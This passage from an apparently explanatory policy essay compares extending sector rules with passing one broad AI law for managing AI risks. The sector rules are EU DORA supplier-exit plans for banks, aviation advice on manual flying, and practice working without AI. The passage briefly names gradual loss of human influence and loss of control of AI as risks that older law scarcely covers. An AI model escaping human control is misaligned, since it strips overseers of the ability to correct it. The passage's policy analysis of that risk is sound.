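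For gradual loss of human influence, the best precedents come from particular industries. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that their critical functions depend on. Such dependence is a real concern with generative AI, which relies on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models, according to a Financial Stability Board finding cited by the World Internet Conference. American aviation regulators have advised airlines since 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often to keep their skills. Hospitals and ministries could similarly be required to practise working without AI. Each industry's regulator would know better than an AI office which skills matter.

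The case for one broad AI law is that these older regulators may not understand the technology and may each assume another is dealing with it. Hung and colleagues similarly worry that organisations shift responsibility among themselves when a document names a risk without saying how to assess it. A broad law would put one body in charge, but that body would be responsible for everything from DNA orders to elections, and the AI Office is already short of safety staff.

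Extending a rule that banks or DNA suppliers already follow may also be quicker than negotiating a new statute covering every pathway. Some of the enacted federal measures that Hung and colleagues studied took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. For loss of control, however, no older body of law gives legislators much to extend.
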